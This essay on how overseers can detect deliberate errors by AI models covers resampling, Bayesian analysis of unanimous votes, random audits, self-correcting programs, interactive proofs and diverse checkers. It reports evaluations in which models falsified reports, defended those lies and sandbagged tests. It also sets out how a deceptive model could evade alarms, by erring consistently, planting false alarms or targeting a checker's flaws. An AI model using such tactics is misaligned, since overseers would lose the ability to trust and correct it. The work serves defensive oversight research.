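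Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy reached 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning and uses only the probabilities of the words. Semantic entropy also raised false alarms, such as treating samples as disagreeing when some gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others as 1998.

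The method targets only arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, because a model can repeat all of these consistently. The method therefore does not target deliberate errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for an error that recurs however the user phrases the question.

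Comparing samples often misses even accidental errors. In a pilot reported in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten responses were identical. Answers can agree in meaning without matching word for word, so semantic entropy probably missed a larger share.

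Li and colleagues then trained models to phrase their answers in more varied ways. The wording became more varied everywhere, but the meaning changed mainly when the model was hallucinating. For Llama 3 8B, the training raised the AUROC on the same set of questions from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. On a trivia test, another model's AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.839, although ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803. The training seems to work by exposing uncertainty, but a model that errs on purpose may know the right answer and so have no uncertainty to expose.

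*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers have the same wrong meaning as the model's most likely answer. In open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling would therefore miss a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

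Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This gap is partly by construction, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors because the samples agreed. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because those classifiers do not compare samples.

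A mistake can also make later samples agree. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined false claims in long responses from four small models. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28–34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in a run, and were nearly four times as numerous. Once a false claim is in the text, the model tends to continue as if it were true. An overseer who resamples should therefore start again from the original question, because samples that continue from the middle of a response already contain its mistakes.

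### How unanimous approval can become less convincing

If disagreement between samples is a warning, unanimity may be reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what else could make the samples agree.

Suppose 10% of the work submitted for review is unsafe. Honest reviewers judge it independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the work is safe or not. There is also a 1% chance that the whole panel is compromised, in which case every reviewer says "safe" regardless of the work. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the work is unsafe after n unanimous "safe" votes is

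0.1(0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01) / [0.1(0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01) + 0.9(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01)].

The top line is the chance that the work is unsafe and everyone approves it. The bottom line adds the chance that the work is safe and everyone approves it.

| Unanimous "safe" votes | Work unsafe, if the panel is certainly honest | Work unsafe, with a 1% chance of a compromised panel | Chance that the panel is compromised |
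|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.00000003% | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 6.9% | 69% |
| Limit | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The first three votes help because three honest reviewers would all approve a piece of unsafe work only one time in a thousand. If unsafe work still passes all three votes, the panel is more likely to be compromised than honestly mistaken, and further votes can't rule that out.

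Further approvals do raise the probability that the panel is compromised, because honest reviewers sometimes reject safe work by mistake. Fifty honest reviewers would all approve a safe piece of work only 0.5% of the time. That is less than the 1% chance that the panel was compromised from the start, so 50 approvals point to a compromised panel. A compromised panel's votes carry no information about the work, so the overseer is left with the 10% they started with.

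In this example, 49 approvals and one objection are far better evidence of safety than 50 approvals. A compromised panel never objects, so the single objection proves the reviewers are honest, and 49 approvals from honest reviewers easily outweigh one objection. But a deceptive model that knew this could arrange for an occasional copy to object.

### Line-ups and prime numbers

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out this effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

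If half of suspects are guilty and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain, and confidence starts to fall after the third witness. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Their other main example comes from cryptography, where software often uses the Rabin–Miller test to check that a large number is prime. A prime always passes. A composite number fails each round with probability at least 3/4, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds this should be 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at f = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in memory for a month. The chance of accepting a composite number is then

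4⁻ᵏ(1 − f) + f,

which never falls below f. By the 21st round the two risks are about equal, and later rounds gain little. The true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended one. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors would reduce it, but a 65th round would not.

Confidence falls in the line-up because witnesses often fail to pick out a guilty suspect, which makes a long run of identifications suspicious. It only levels off in the prime test, since a prime passes every round and a long run of passes is therefore expected.

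The blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* objected that Gunn and colleagues had no data from real line-ups, and suggested that their conclusion depended heavily on assuming independence. One reader suggested that witnesses may all choose the same person simply because of an obvious feature, such as blond hair.

The same objection applies to copies of an AI model, whose honest mistakes are far from independent. Suppose an honest model always rejects the same tenth of safe work and always approves the same tenth of unsafe work. The chance that the work is unsafe is then 1.3% whether one copy approves it or all 50 do. If the model instead never rejects safe work, as Rabin–Miller never rejects a prime, and its mistakes on unsafe work are independent, the chance settles at about 0.11% as approvals accumulate, without ever rising. Unanimity among 50 copies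 is therefore suspicious only if honest copies would normally disagree sometimes on that kind of question.

The example also assumes that a compromised panel is equally likely whether the work is safe or unsafe. This is too optimistic if one deceptive model both writes and reviews the work. Gunn and colleagues point out that the final probability depends on how often the hidden failure occurs under each possibility. If 80% of compromised panels review unsafe work, the chance that the work is unsafe is 1.2% after three unanimous votes, 2.2% after nine and 55% after 50, and it approaches 80% as more unanimous votes are added.

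### When the vote fails and the alarm works

Suppose a model deliberately answers a target question incorrectly 80% of the time. A majority of nine samples will be wrong 98% of the time, but at least one sample will be right 87% of the time.

| Chance that each sample errs | Majority of nine wrong | At least one of nine right | Samples needed for a 95% chance of one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
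| 60% | 73% | 99% | 6 |
| 80% | 98% | 87% | 14 |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 37% | 59 |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 9% | 299 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

If each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, adding samples makes a wrong majority more likely, but it also gives the right answer more chances to appear. The overseer should therefore keep the dissenting answers instead of reporting only the winning one.

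Disagreement between samples doesn't show which answer is right, and most disagreements have innocent causes. Suppose a model deliberately targets 1% of questions and answers those wrongly in 80% of samples. If its samples on the other questions err independently 10% of the time, nine samples will disagree on 61% of those questions, and only 1.4% of all disagreements will come from targeted questions. If the honest error rate is just 0.1%, about half of all disagreements will come from targeted questions. Disagreement is therefore most useful as a warning sign when the model is otherwise very consistent.

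The overseer can also turn the alarm into a strict voting rule and accept work only if all nine samples approve it. This cuts the chance of accepting the target from 98% to 13%. But if honest samples reject safe work 10% of the time, the rule also rejects 61% of safe work. Li and Hai's stricter approval thresholds involve the same trade-off. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much effort a closer check takes and how bad a wrong acceptance would be.

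### How consistent current models are

All this depends on how much a model's answers vary when it fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by taking at least 30 samples per question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes from sample to sample, called variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

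On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, a larger share of the error varied between samples when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of this, because harder questions take more reasoning. But Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short responses to the same question, and a larger share of the error varied among the long ones, although accuracy was about the same.

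Averaging up to 32 samples from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of samples but did not change the bias. Voting likewise reduces only the variable part of the error.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be good news for an overseer who resamples. However, they believe the rewards in their tasks were well specified. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

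### A dispute over the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, criticise the metric. For a multiple-choice question, it is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g),

where m is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the right one. If eight of nine samples are right, both shares are 8/9 and the score is 1, the maximum. If eight of nine give the same wrong answer and one is right, the score is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125. A nearly perfect model thus counts as completely incoherent.

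The metric can therefore rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. Hägele and colleagues had reported that larger models were sometimes more incoherent, especially on hard questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed three families of open models with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

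The criticism is convincing on model size but less so on the length of reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which should have lowered the metric, but it rose. Accuracy also can't explain the difference between long and short responses to the same question, since it was similar for both. The metric is a good measure of how much of a model's error a vote could remove, but an overseer who wants an alarm needs to know how often the samples differ at all.

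To measure how often models contradict themselves, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that a coherent model should answer consistently, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

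Models that researchers had deliberately misaligned with narrow training were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself all 20 times, but after training on insecure code it claimed five incompatible identities. Across all the questions, that version's answers varied as much as if they were split evenly among about 2.4 positions. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

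Narrow training may simply have damaged these models. The model trained on insecure code also scored 16 percentage points lower on a grade-school arithmetic test, although others became less consistent without losing any accuracy on that test. For two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought consistency back to normal.

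This weakens some of the evidence that deception would be inconsistent. The GPT-4o models in *Conditional misalignment* misbehaved on only a small share of calls, which suggested that honest samples would usually outnumber bad ones. But those models had also been trained on insecure code, and their inconsistency may be a side effect of that training. A model that acquired an aim during broad training might be as consistent as any other frontier model.

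Twenty samples cannot establish near-perfect consistency. A model that departs from its usual answer on 14% of calls still has a 5% chance of giving 20 matching answers. Graham and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent.

### How often models deceive on the same task

Tests for deception give more direct evidence. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research describes a test in which a model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor. Honest readings would lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Apollo gives the model a goal and, in some runs, tells it that nothing else matters. Apollo also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual safety training.

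The table's first column of figures shows how often a single run produced a false report. The other two show what would happen with nine runs if each independently had the same chance of producing one.

| Model and instructions | One false report | Majority of nine false | Nine reports disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary goal | 3% | 0.0003% | 24% |
| GPT-5, strongly worded goal | 21% | 2.4% | 88% |
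| Helpful-only GPT-5, ordinary goal | 93% | 99.98% | 48% |
| Helpful-only GPT-5, strongly worded goal | 99% | over 99.99% | 9% |

On these figures, voting would work well for the standard GPT-5 and fail almost completely for the helpful-only version. The alarm would catch the latter about half the time with an ordinary goal, but rarely with a strongly worded one. Safety training therefore made deception both less common and less consistent, and both changes help the overseer.

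The published rates, however, combine results from more than one scenario. The 21% might mean that GPT-5 always lies in about a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, in which case nine runs of any one scenario would always agree. Only the rates for each prompt could show whether this is the case.

Asking the same run again would have helped little. With the strongly worded goal, GPT-5 gave a false report in 21% of runs and stood by it during the audit in 18% of runs. With the ordinary goal, both figures were 3%. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature. A fresh copy is a better source of disagreement because it has no earlier report to defend.

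In 48% of samples across Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 also reasoned about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it recognised that its alignment was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. Later models are harder to assess because the summaries in Apollo's *Scheming research* mostly give no rates. They report evidence that a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed in 2025, and describe low rates of deception and deliberate underperformance for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

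The prompt can affect scheming (the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal) as much as the model does. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on 400 scenarios and varied the goal, the pressure, the hints and the monitoring. Giving the model an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than anything else they varied. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed in a trial run, so we can learn little about ordinary use from their rates.

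A model's capability does not reliably predict its consistency either. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no clear trend in attempts to cheat on one of its evaluations as models became more capable, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more. An overseer therefore has to measure consistency separately for each model.

### Traces of deliberate underperformance

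Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, can be detectable even if the samples agree. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from the tests clinicians use to detect faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations lower, and is hard to explain unless the person knows many of the right answers and avoids them.

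When told to underperform, the small models in that study instead favoured certain positions in the list of options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, when given such an instruction, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%.

Shuffling the options can expose a model that always picks E, because copies that seemed to agree will give different answers when each sees a different order. It would not expose a model that picked a wrong answer by its content and chose it wherever it appeared. A model can also avoid a suspiciously low score by failing only a few questions. Both studies used small models that were instructed to underperform, so a capable model with its own reason to underperform may well do it more skilfully.

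### What a strategic model would need

A model that knew about an alarm would have to err far more consistently than one that faced only a vote. Suppose again that a deliberate error is worthwhile only if it has at least a 90% chance of success. Against a majority vote of nine, each copy has to err on at least 70% of calls. If any disagreement leads the overseer to find the error, all nine copies have to give the same wrong answer, so each has to err on at least 98.8% of calls. With 50 samples, the figure is 99.8%.

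No experiment so far shows whether frontier models could reach this level on purpose, though they are already very consistent on short questions. The finding that long reasoning makes errors more variable mostly concerns questions that the models were trying to answer correctly, so it may not apply to deliberate errors. An honest model that makes mistakes on a difficult problem can give many different answers, whereas a deceptive reviewer that has found the back door only has to decide not to mention it, which may take very little reasoning.

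A strategic model also has to understand what the overseer is looking for, and current models often don't. The news site Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples. Copies that guess differently may act differently and set off the alarm, but copies that all make the same wrong guess may still agree.

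If a model cannot deceive consistently enough to avoid disagreement between samples, its best option may be to answer honestly. Checking for disagreement has then prevented the error, but the overseer sees nine copies agree, just as they would if all nine had deceived successfully. A model could also disagree with itself on ordinary questions so that the overseer gets used to false alarms and stops investigating them, though this would make the model less useful and the overseer might replace it. Monitoring can backfire in other ways too. In several of the models that Ruan and colleagues tested, scheming increased when the instructions said that only actions were monitored.

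The overseer can make it harder for the copies to stay consistent by giving them different prompts, since some may then fail to recognise the target. Simple rewording is probably not enough. Graham and colleagues asked frontier models 20 factual questions in three framings, for example with a promised tip or a threat, and every model gave compatible answers on at least 17. The prompts would have to differ in how much they reveal about the purpose of the question.

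## Checks that work without independent errors

If every copy of a model can give the same false answer for the same reason, the overseer needs protection that the model does not control. This can come from the overseer's own random choices, such as which pieces of work to inspect, or from a checker with different aims. Neither requires the copies' errors to be independent of one another. Random inspection works as long as the choice of what to inspect is independent of where the errors are, which the overseer can ensure by choosing at random, in private, after the model has finished.

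### Random audits by a trusted checker

In a random audit, the overseer picks some of the finished work by chance and gives it to a trusted checker. This could be a person, or a model that is unlikely to deceive, often because it is weaker. Suppose the checker inspects each piece of work with probability q and recognises every error it sees. If the model has put k deliberate errors in separate pieces of work, they all escape inspection with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of auditing at least one is

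1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the audit catches each error with probability q = 1%, it catches at least one of 100 errors 63% of the time and at least one of 300 errors 95% of the time. These probabilities do not depend on the correlation between the copies' errors. If 300 copies each make one deliberate error, the audit is equally likely to catch at least one whether the copies all have the same reason or each has a different one.

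Catching one error in 300 is useful only if the overseer acts on it. In volunteer computing, members of the public lend their computers to a large calculation, and a few return false results on purpose. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a response in which the server recomputes a random share of the results. When it catches a false one, it discards everything that volunteer has submitted and, if possible, bars the volunteer from returning.

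The same rule limits what a deceptive model can achieve. If it makes k errors, an average of k(1 − q)ᵏ survive, which is largest when k is about 1/q. At a 1% audit rate, the model does best by making about 100 errors. All 100 survive 37% of the time, and otherwise the overseer discards them all, so about 37 survive on average. This average is the same whether the model has done ten thousand pieces of work or ten million.

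Sarmenta compared this approach with voting. If a fifth of the volunteers are saboteurs, voting alone would need more than 32 times the original computation to reduce the error rate to one in a million, while combining votes with spot-checks would need only about three times. But the server could always pass the work to honest volunteers. An overseer who catches one copy of a deceptive model has to discard the work of every copy, since the others would keep making the same errors, and then needs someone else to redo it.

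### Many small errors or one disastrous one

A 1% audit is nearly useless against a model that needs to make only one error. To have a 95% chance of catching that error, the overseer would have to audit 95% of the work.

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* helps identify when audits are enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Handling refunds for a shop is low-stakes because a few wrong refunds do little damage, and the shop can correct the model before they add up. Writing the software that guards a model's weights is not low-stakes, because a single back door may cause harm that no retraining can undo.

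The overseer can audit sensitive work more often. If getting caught is nine times as bad for the model as success is good, an audit rate above 10% gives a deliberate error negative expected value for the model. This deters only a model that weighs the risk this way, and a model that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose.

Audits also fail if the checker cannot recognise the errors. If the checker recognises each error with probability d, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ. The table assumes an audit rate of 1%.

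| Deliberate errors | Checker recognises all | Checker recognises half | Checker recognises none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 0% |

The last column can apply even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the pieces. The last column also applies when the checker is another copy of the deceptive model and deliberately lets the errors through.

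### Checking someone else's figures

Spot-checks can also let an auditor leave most of the evaluation work to an untrusted party. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers an auditor with few resources who wants to verify a company's claim about its model, for example that it responds harmfully to 2% of prompts. To estimate that rate to within g, the auditor would normally need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, or about 10,000 for an accuracy of one percentage point. If the company submits a verdict on each prompt, the auditor needs to repeat only on the order of 1/g evaluations.

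To shift the average by one percentage point, the company has to give a false verdict on at least 1% of the prompts. By the audit formula, an auditor who checks only 300 prompts at random will find at least one of these false verdicts 95% of the time.

If the prompts come from real use, the auditor still has to collect all of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in general. If a program generates the prompts, the two sides can agree on a random seed that neither could have chosen, such as a lottery result. The auditor then needs to generate only the prompts it checks.

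Honest disagreement weakens the method. Two people may judge the same response differently, especially on matters of safety or ethics, so a mismatch does not prove that the company lied. In the protocol that Couteau and colleagues designed for this case, the usable gap shrinks by twice the average disagreement. If the two sides disagree completely on 1% of prompts and agree on the rest, a gap of five percentage points shrinks to three, and the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many evaluations. A gap of two points shrinks to zero, so the auditor can no longer use it.

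Errors on rare target questions are still hard to catch. If the company's verdicts are false on only one prompt in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding a false verdict.

### Programs that correct themselves

If the overseer cares about one particular question, a random choice can still help if the overseer can disguise the question. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993), Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a way to disguise the inputs to some mathematical functions. Their method gets the right answer from a program that is wrong on exactly the input the user cares about.

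It is simplest for a linear function, which is one where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute f but is sometimes wrong. The user draws a random number r, asks the program for P(x + r) and P(r), and calculates

f(x) = P(x + r) − P(r).

This result is correct whenever both of the program's answers are correct. Suppose that f(x) = 3x, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99, and that the program always gives a wrong value for x = 20, where the right value is 60. The user draws r = 57 and asks about 20 + 57 = 77 and 57. The program answers 31 (from 231) and 71 (from 171). The difference is −40, which is 60 in this arithmetic, so the user gets the right answer for 20 without asking the program about 20.

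Each question is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever x is. If the program is wrong on a share δ (delta) of inputs, each of its two answers is wrong with probability δ, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the example of a program that is right on four-fifths of inputs. The result is right at least three-fifths of the time, so a majority vote over enough rounds, each with a new r, is almost certain to be right.

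Suppose the program is wrong on 1% of inputs and x is one of them. A thousand copies asked directly about x would all give a wrong answer. A single round with a random r is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer from nine rounds is wrong less than once in two million times.

Using identical copies does not weaken this check, even if they all fail on the same inputs. Each round uses a new random number, and the set of bad inputs does not depend on that number, so the rounds are independent. The check would work equally well if the user put every question to the same program.

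An AI model, unlike a simple program, might work out what the overseer is doing. Either question alone reveals nothing about x, but a copy that sees both can subtract one from the other to find x. The overseer therefore has to send the questions to separate copies that cannot communicate. *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (Feigenbaum and Fortnow) describes related schemes in which a user hides a question by dividing it among physically separated machines.

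The method also needs a program that is right on most inputs. Warmbrand warns against checking the program against a second one, which may share its mistakes. Blum and colleagues instead test whether the program's answers are consistent with one another. For a program P that computes the remainder after division by a fixed number, one test draws two random inputs and checks that P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always answers 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1, which would catch it.

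The numbers in these tests are as random as those in real use. A copy that sees one number cannot tell whether it is being tested, so it cannot hold back its errors until real use.

Each round of multiplication needs four calls because the user has to disguise both numbers. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four answers are right at least three-quarters of the time. Warmbrand gives the number of rounds needed for an error rate β as 12 ln(1/β), which is 166 rounds, or 664 calls, for one error in a million. That is many calls for one multiplication, but the guarantee holds for any errors within the one-in-16 limit, including deliberate ones.

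### Removing a back door without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to machine learning. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is accurate overall, but its developer has secretly made it approve returns from certain people. Earlier research had shown that a developer can sometimes hide such a back door so well that finding it would require breaking standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues' defence is designed to remove the back door without finding it, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands without seeing them.

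Their defence queries the model at random points related to the input of interest and combines the answers. It works only if the true answers are close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. They make no assumptions about the model that they cannot check directly. The defence guarantees answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same as they would have been without the back door, but it does not guarantee the true answer for every input.

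An older technique, randomised smoothing, queries the model at many points near the input and combines the results. It works against some attacks but not against a malicious developer, who can corrupt the model's outputs for every point near a chosen input without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy. Rewording a question for each of nine copies of the model has the same weakness, because every version is still close to the original.

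### Questions that resist disguise

Most questions that overseers care about lack the structure these methods need. An overseer cannot add a random program to a suspicious one, ask whether the sum contains a back door, and then subtract to find out whether the suspicious program has one. There is also no obvious way to work out whether a contract is fair from verdicts on random contracts.

The missing property is called random self-reducibility. A problem has it if the answer to any instance can be computed efficiently from the answers to random instances, each of which reveals nothing about the original except its length. NP-complete problems almost certainly lack the simplest form of this property, in which the user chooses all the random instances at once. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if even one of these problems had it, a large family of complexity classes that most experts believe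 to be distinct would collapse into a few.

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. One example is deciding whether any set of choices satisfies a long list of constraints. A model that answers "yes" can show the choices, and the overseer can confirm that they work. A "no" generally has no comparably short proof. Searching for a back door is similar. A reviewer who finds one can point to the code that opens it, but a reviewer who reports that the program is safe usually has nothing so simple to show.

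A problem's difficulty does not prevent it from being randomly self-reducible. The permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, is thought to be even harder to compute than NP-complete problems are to solve, yet it is randomly self-reducible because it is a polynomial.

### Interactive proofs

Interactive proofs can verify answers to a much wider range of mathematical questions. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, whatever it does, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with some small probability.

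Suppose a model claims that no relabelling of the parts would turn one wiring diagram into another. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two diagrams, relabels its parts at random, shows the model the result, and asks which diagram it came from. If the claim is true, a capable model can always tell. If the claim is false, the relabelled diagram is equally likely to have come from either, so the model can only guess. It will guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

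The model's aims do not affect this calculation. Copies of the model could plan their answers together and would still have to guess the result of each coin toss. But the verifier must keep the coin tosses secret. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) explains that the prover cannot predict the verifier's messages because only the verifier has access to the randomness.

Researchers have trained models to produce such proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, human-written verifier checks each answer by questioning the model. The training measures how often the verifier accepts the model's proofs on a typical set of questions, but soundness has to hold against every prover. A deceptive model could therefore fail to prove a true answer on a target question, but it would have very little chance of getting a false one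 accepted.

Standard interactive proofs need a task with an exact mathematical definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to some tasks that also depend on an outside source, such as an expert's judgement of each passage in a long contract. The model reports what the expert would say about every passage, and the verifier asks the expert about a few. In some versions, the model must first send a checksum, a short value calculated from all its reports, so that it cannot change them undetected after the verifier reveals which ones it will check.

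This works if the task is robust, meaning that the result would stay the same even if a small share ε of the judgements were wrong. The verifier then has to consult the expert on the order of 1/ε times, with extra factors that depend on the protocol. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier may have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would not help with a search for one back door among 1,000 functions. If n people judge each function, a dishonest prover has to falsify only a little over half of the judgements on one function, which is about 0.05% of all the judgements, however large n is. To catch this, the verifier would need on the order of 2,000 consultations, more than the 1,000 it would take to ask an expert about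 each function once.

The guarantees also assume that the verifier carries out its checks correctly, since random questions protect the overseer only if the verifier can judge the replies. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model acting as verifier may reject valid answers or miss the flaw in a bad argument when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

### A simple checker that may be perfect

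Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor on their own. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults. It was allowed to fail on up to one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

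Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable such a pair is. Let p_A be the probability that the main system, channel A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the backup, channel B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is then at most

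p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 0.1% and p_B = 1%, for example, the bound is 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. For their proof, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The risk is therefore at most the probability that B is imperfect, multiplied by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect. Knowing whether B has a design fault doesn't help predict whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the second probability is p_A.

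The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels cannot be multiplied this way, because both channels may fail on the same difficult demands, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Perfection avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole channel. Channel B either has a fault or doesn't, however hard the current demand is.

Suppose that channel A is a deceptive model and channel B is a simple program that checks its work. If the model knows B's flaws, it can aim its errors at them. The bound already covers this case because it assumes that an imperfect B misses every error. But the model can also decide whether to err based on whether it has found a flaw. Whether A fails then depends heavily on whether B has a flaw, so the last step of the proof no longer holds.

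The table shows the effect when p_B = 1%.

| Behaviour of channel A | Chance that A fails if B is imperfect | Risk that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fails by accident on 0.1% of demands | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Fails on 0.1% of demands overall, but only if B is imperfect | 10% | 0.1% |
| Always errs on a target question if B is imperfect | 100% | 1% |

In the middle row, the model's overall failure rate is the same as in the top row, but the risk is a hundred times higher. Testing cannot rule out the bottom row, since the model may make no errors until a target question arrives. The overseer should therefore ignore the model's record and use p_B alone as the bound. This is weaker than Littlewood and Rushby's result but still valuable, because a perfect checker stops every error it covers, even if the model has read all of the checker's code.

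The protection depends on keeping the two channels separate. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for anything that could defeat both, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, so the bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. C could be far larger if a deceptive model helped write the checker or supplies the data the checker reads.

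A proof of correctness does not guarantee that a program is perfect, because it only shows that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A proof checker like the one used for Fermat's Last Theorem could be flawless and still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone other than the model has to confirm that the statement matches what the overseer meant. For most work, nobody knows how to write the whole requirement in a form that a simple program can check. But a simple checker can often enforce part of it, for example by blocking any program that tries to open a network connection.

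### Mixing different models

An overseer who needs judgement that a simple program cannot supply may consult several different models, hoping that at least some are honest. A model is disloyal if it would err deliberately on a target question, and the benefit of consulting several depends on how strongly disloyalty is correlated across them. That correlation may be higher or lower than the correlation between their accidental errors.

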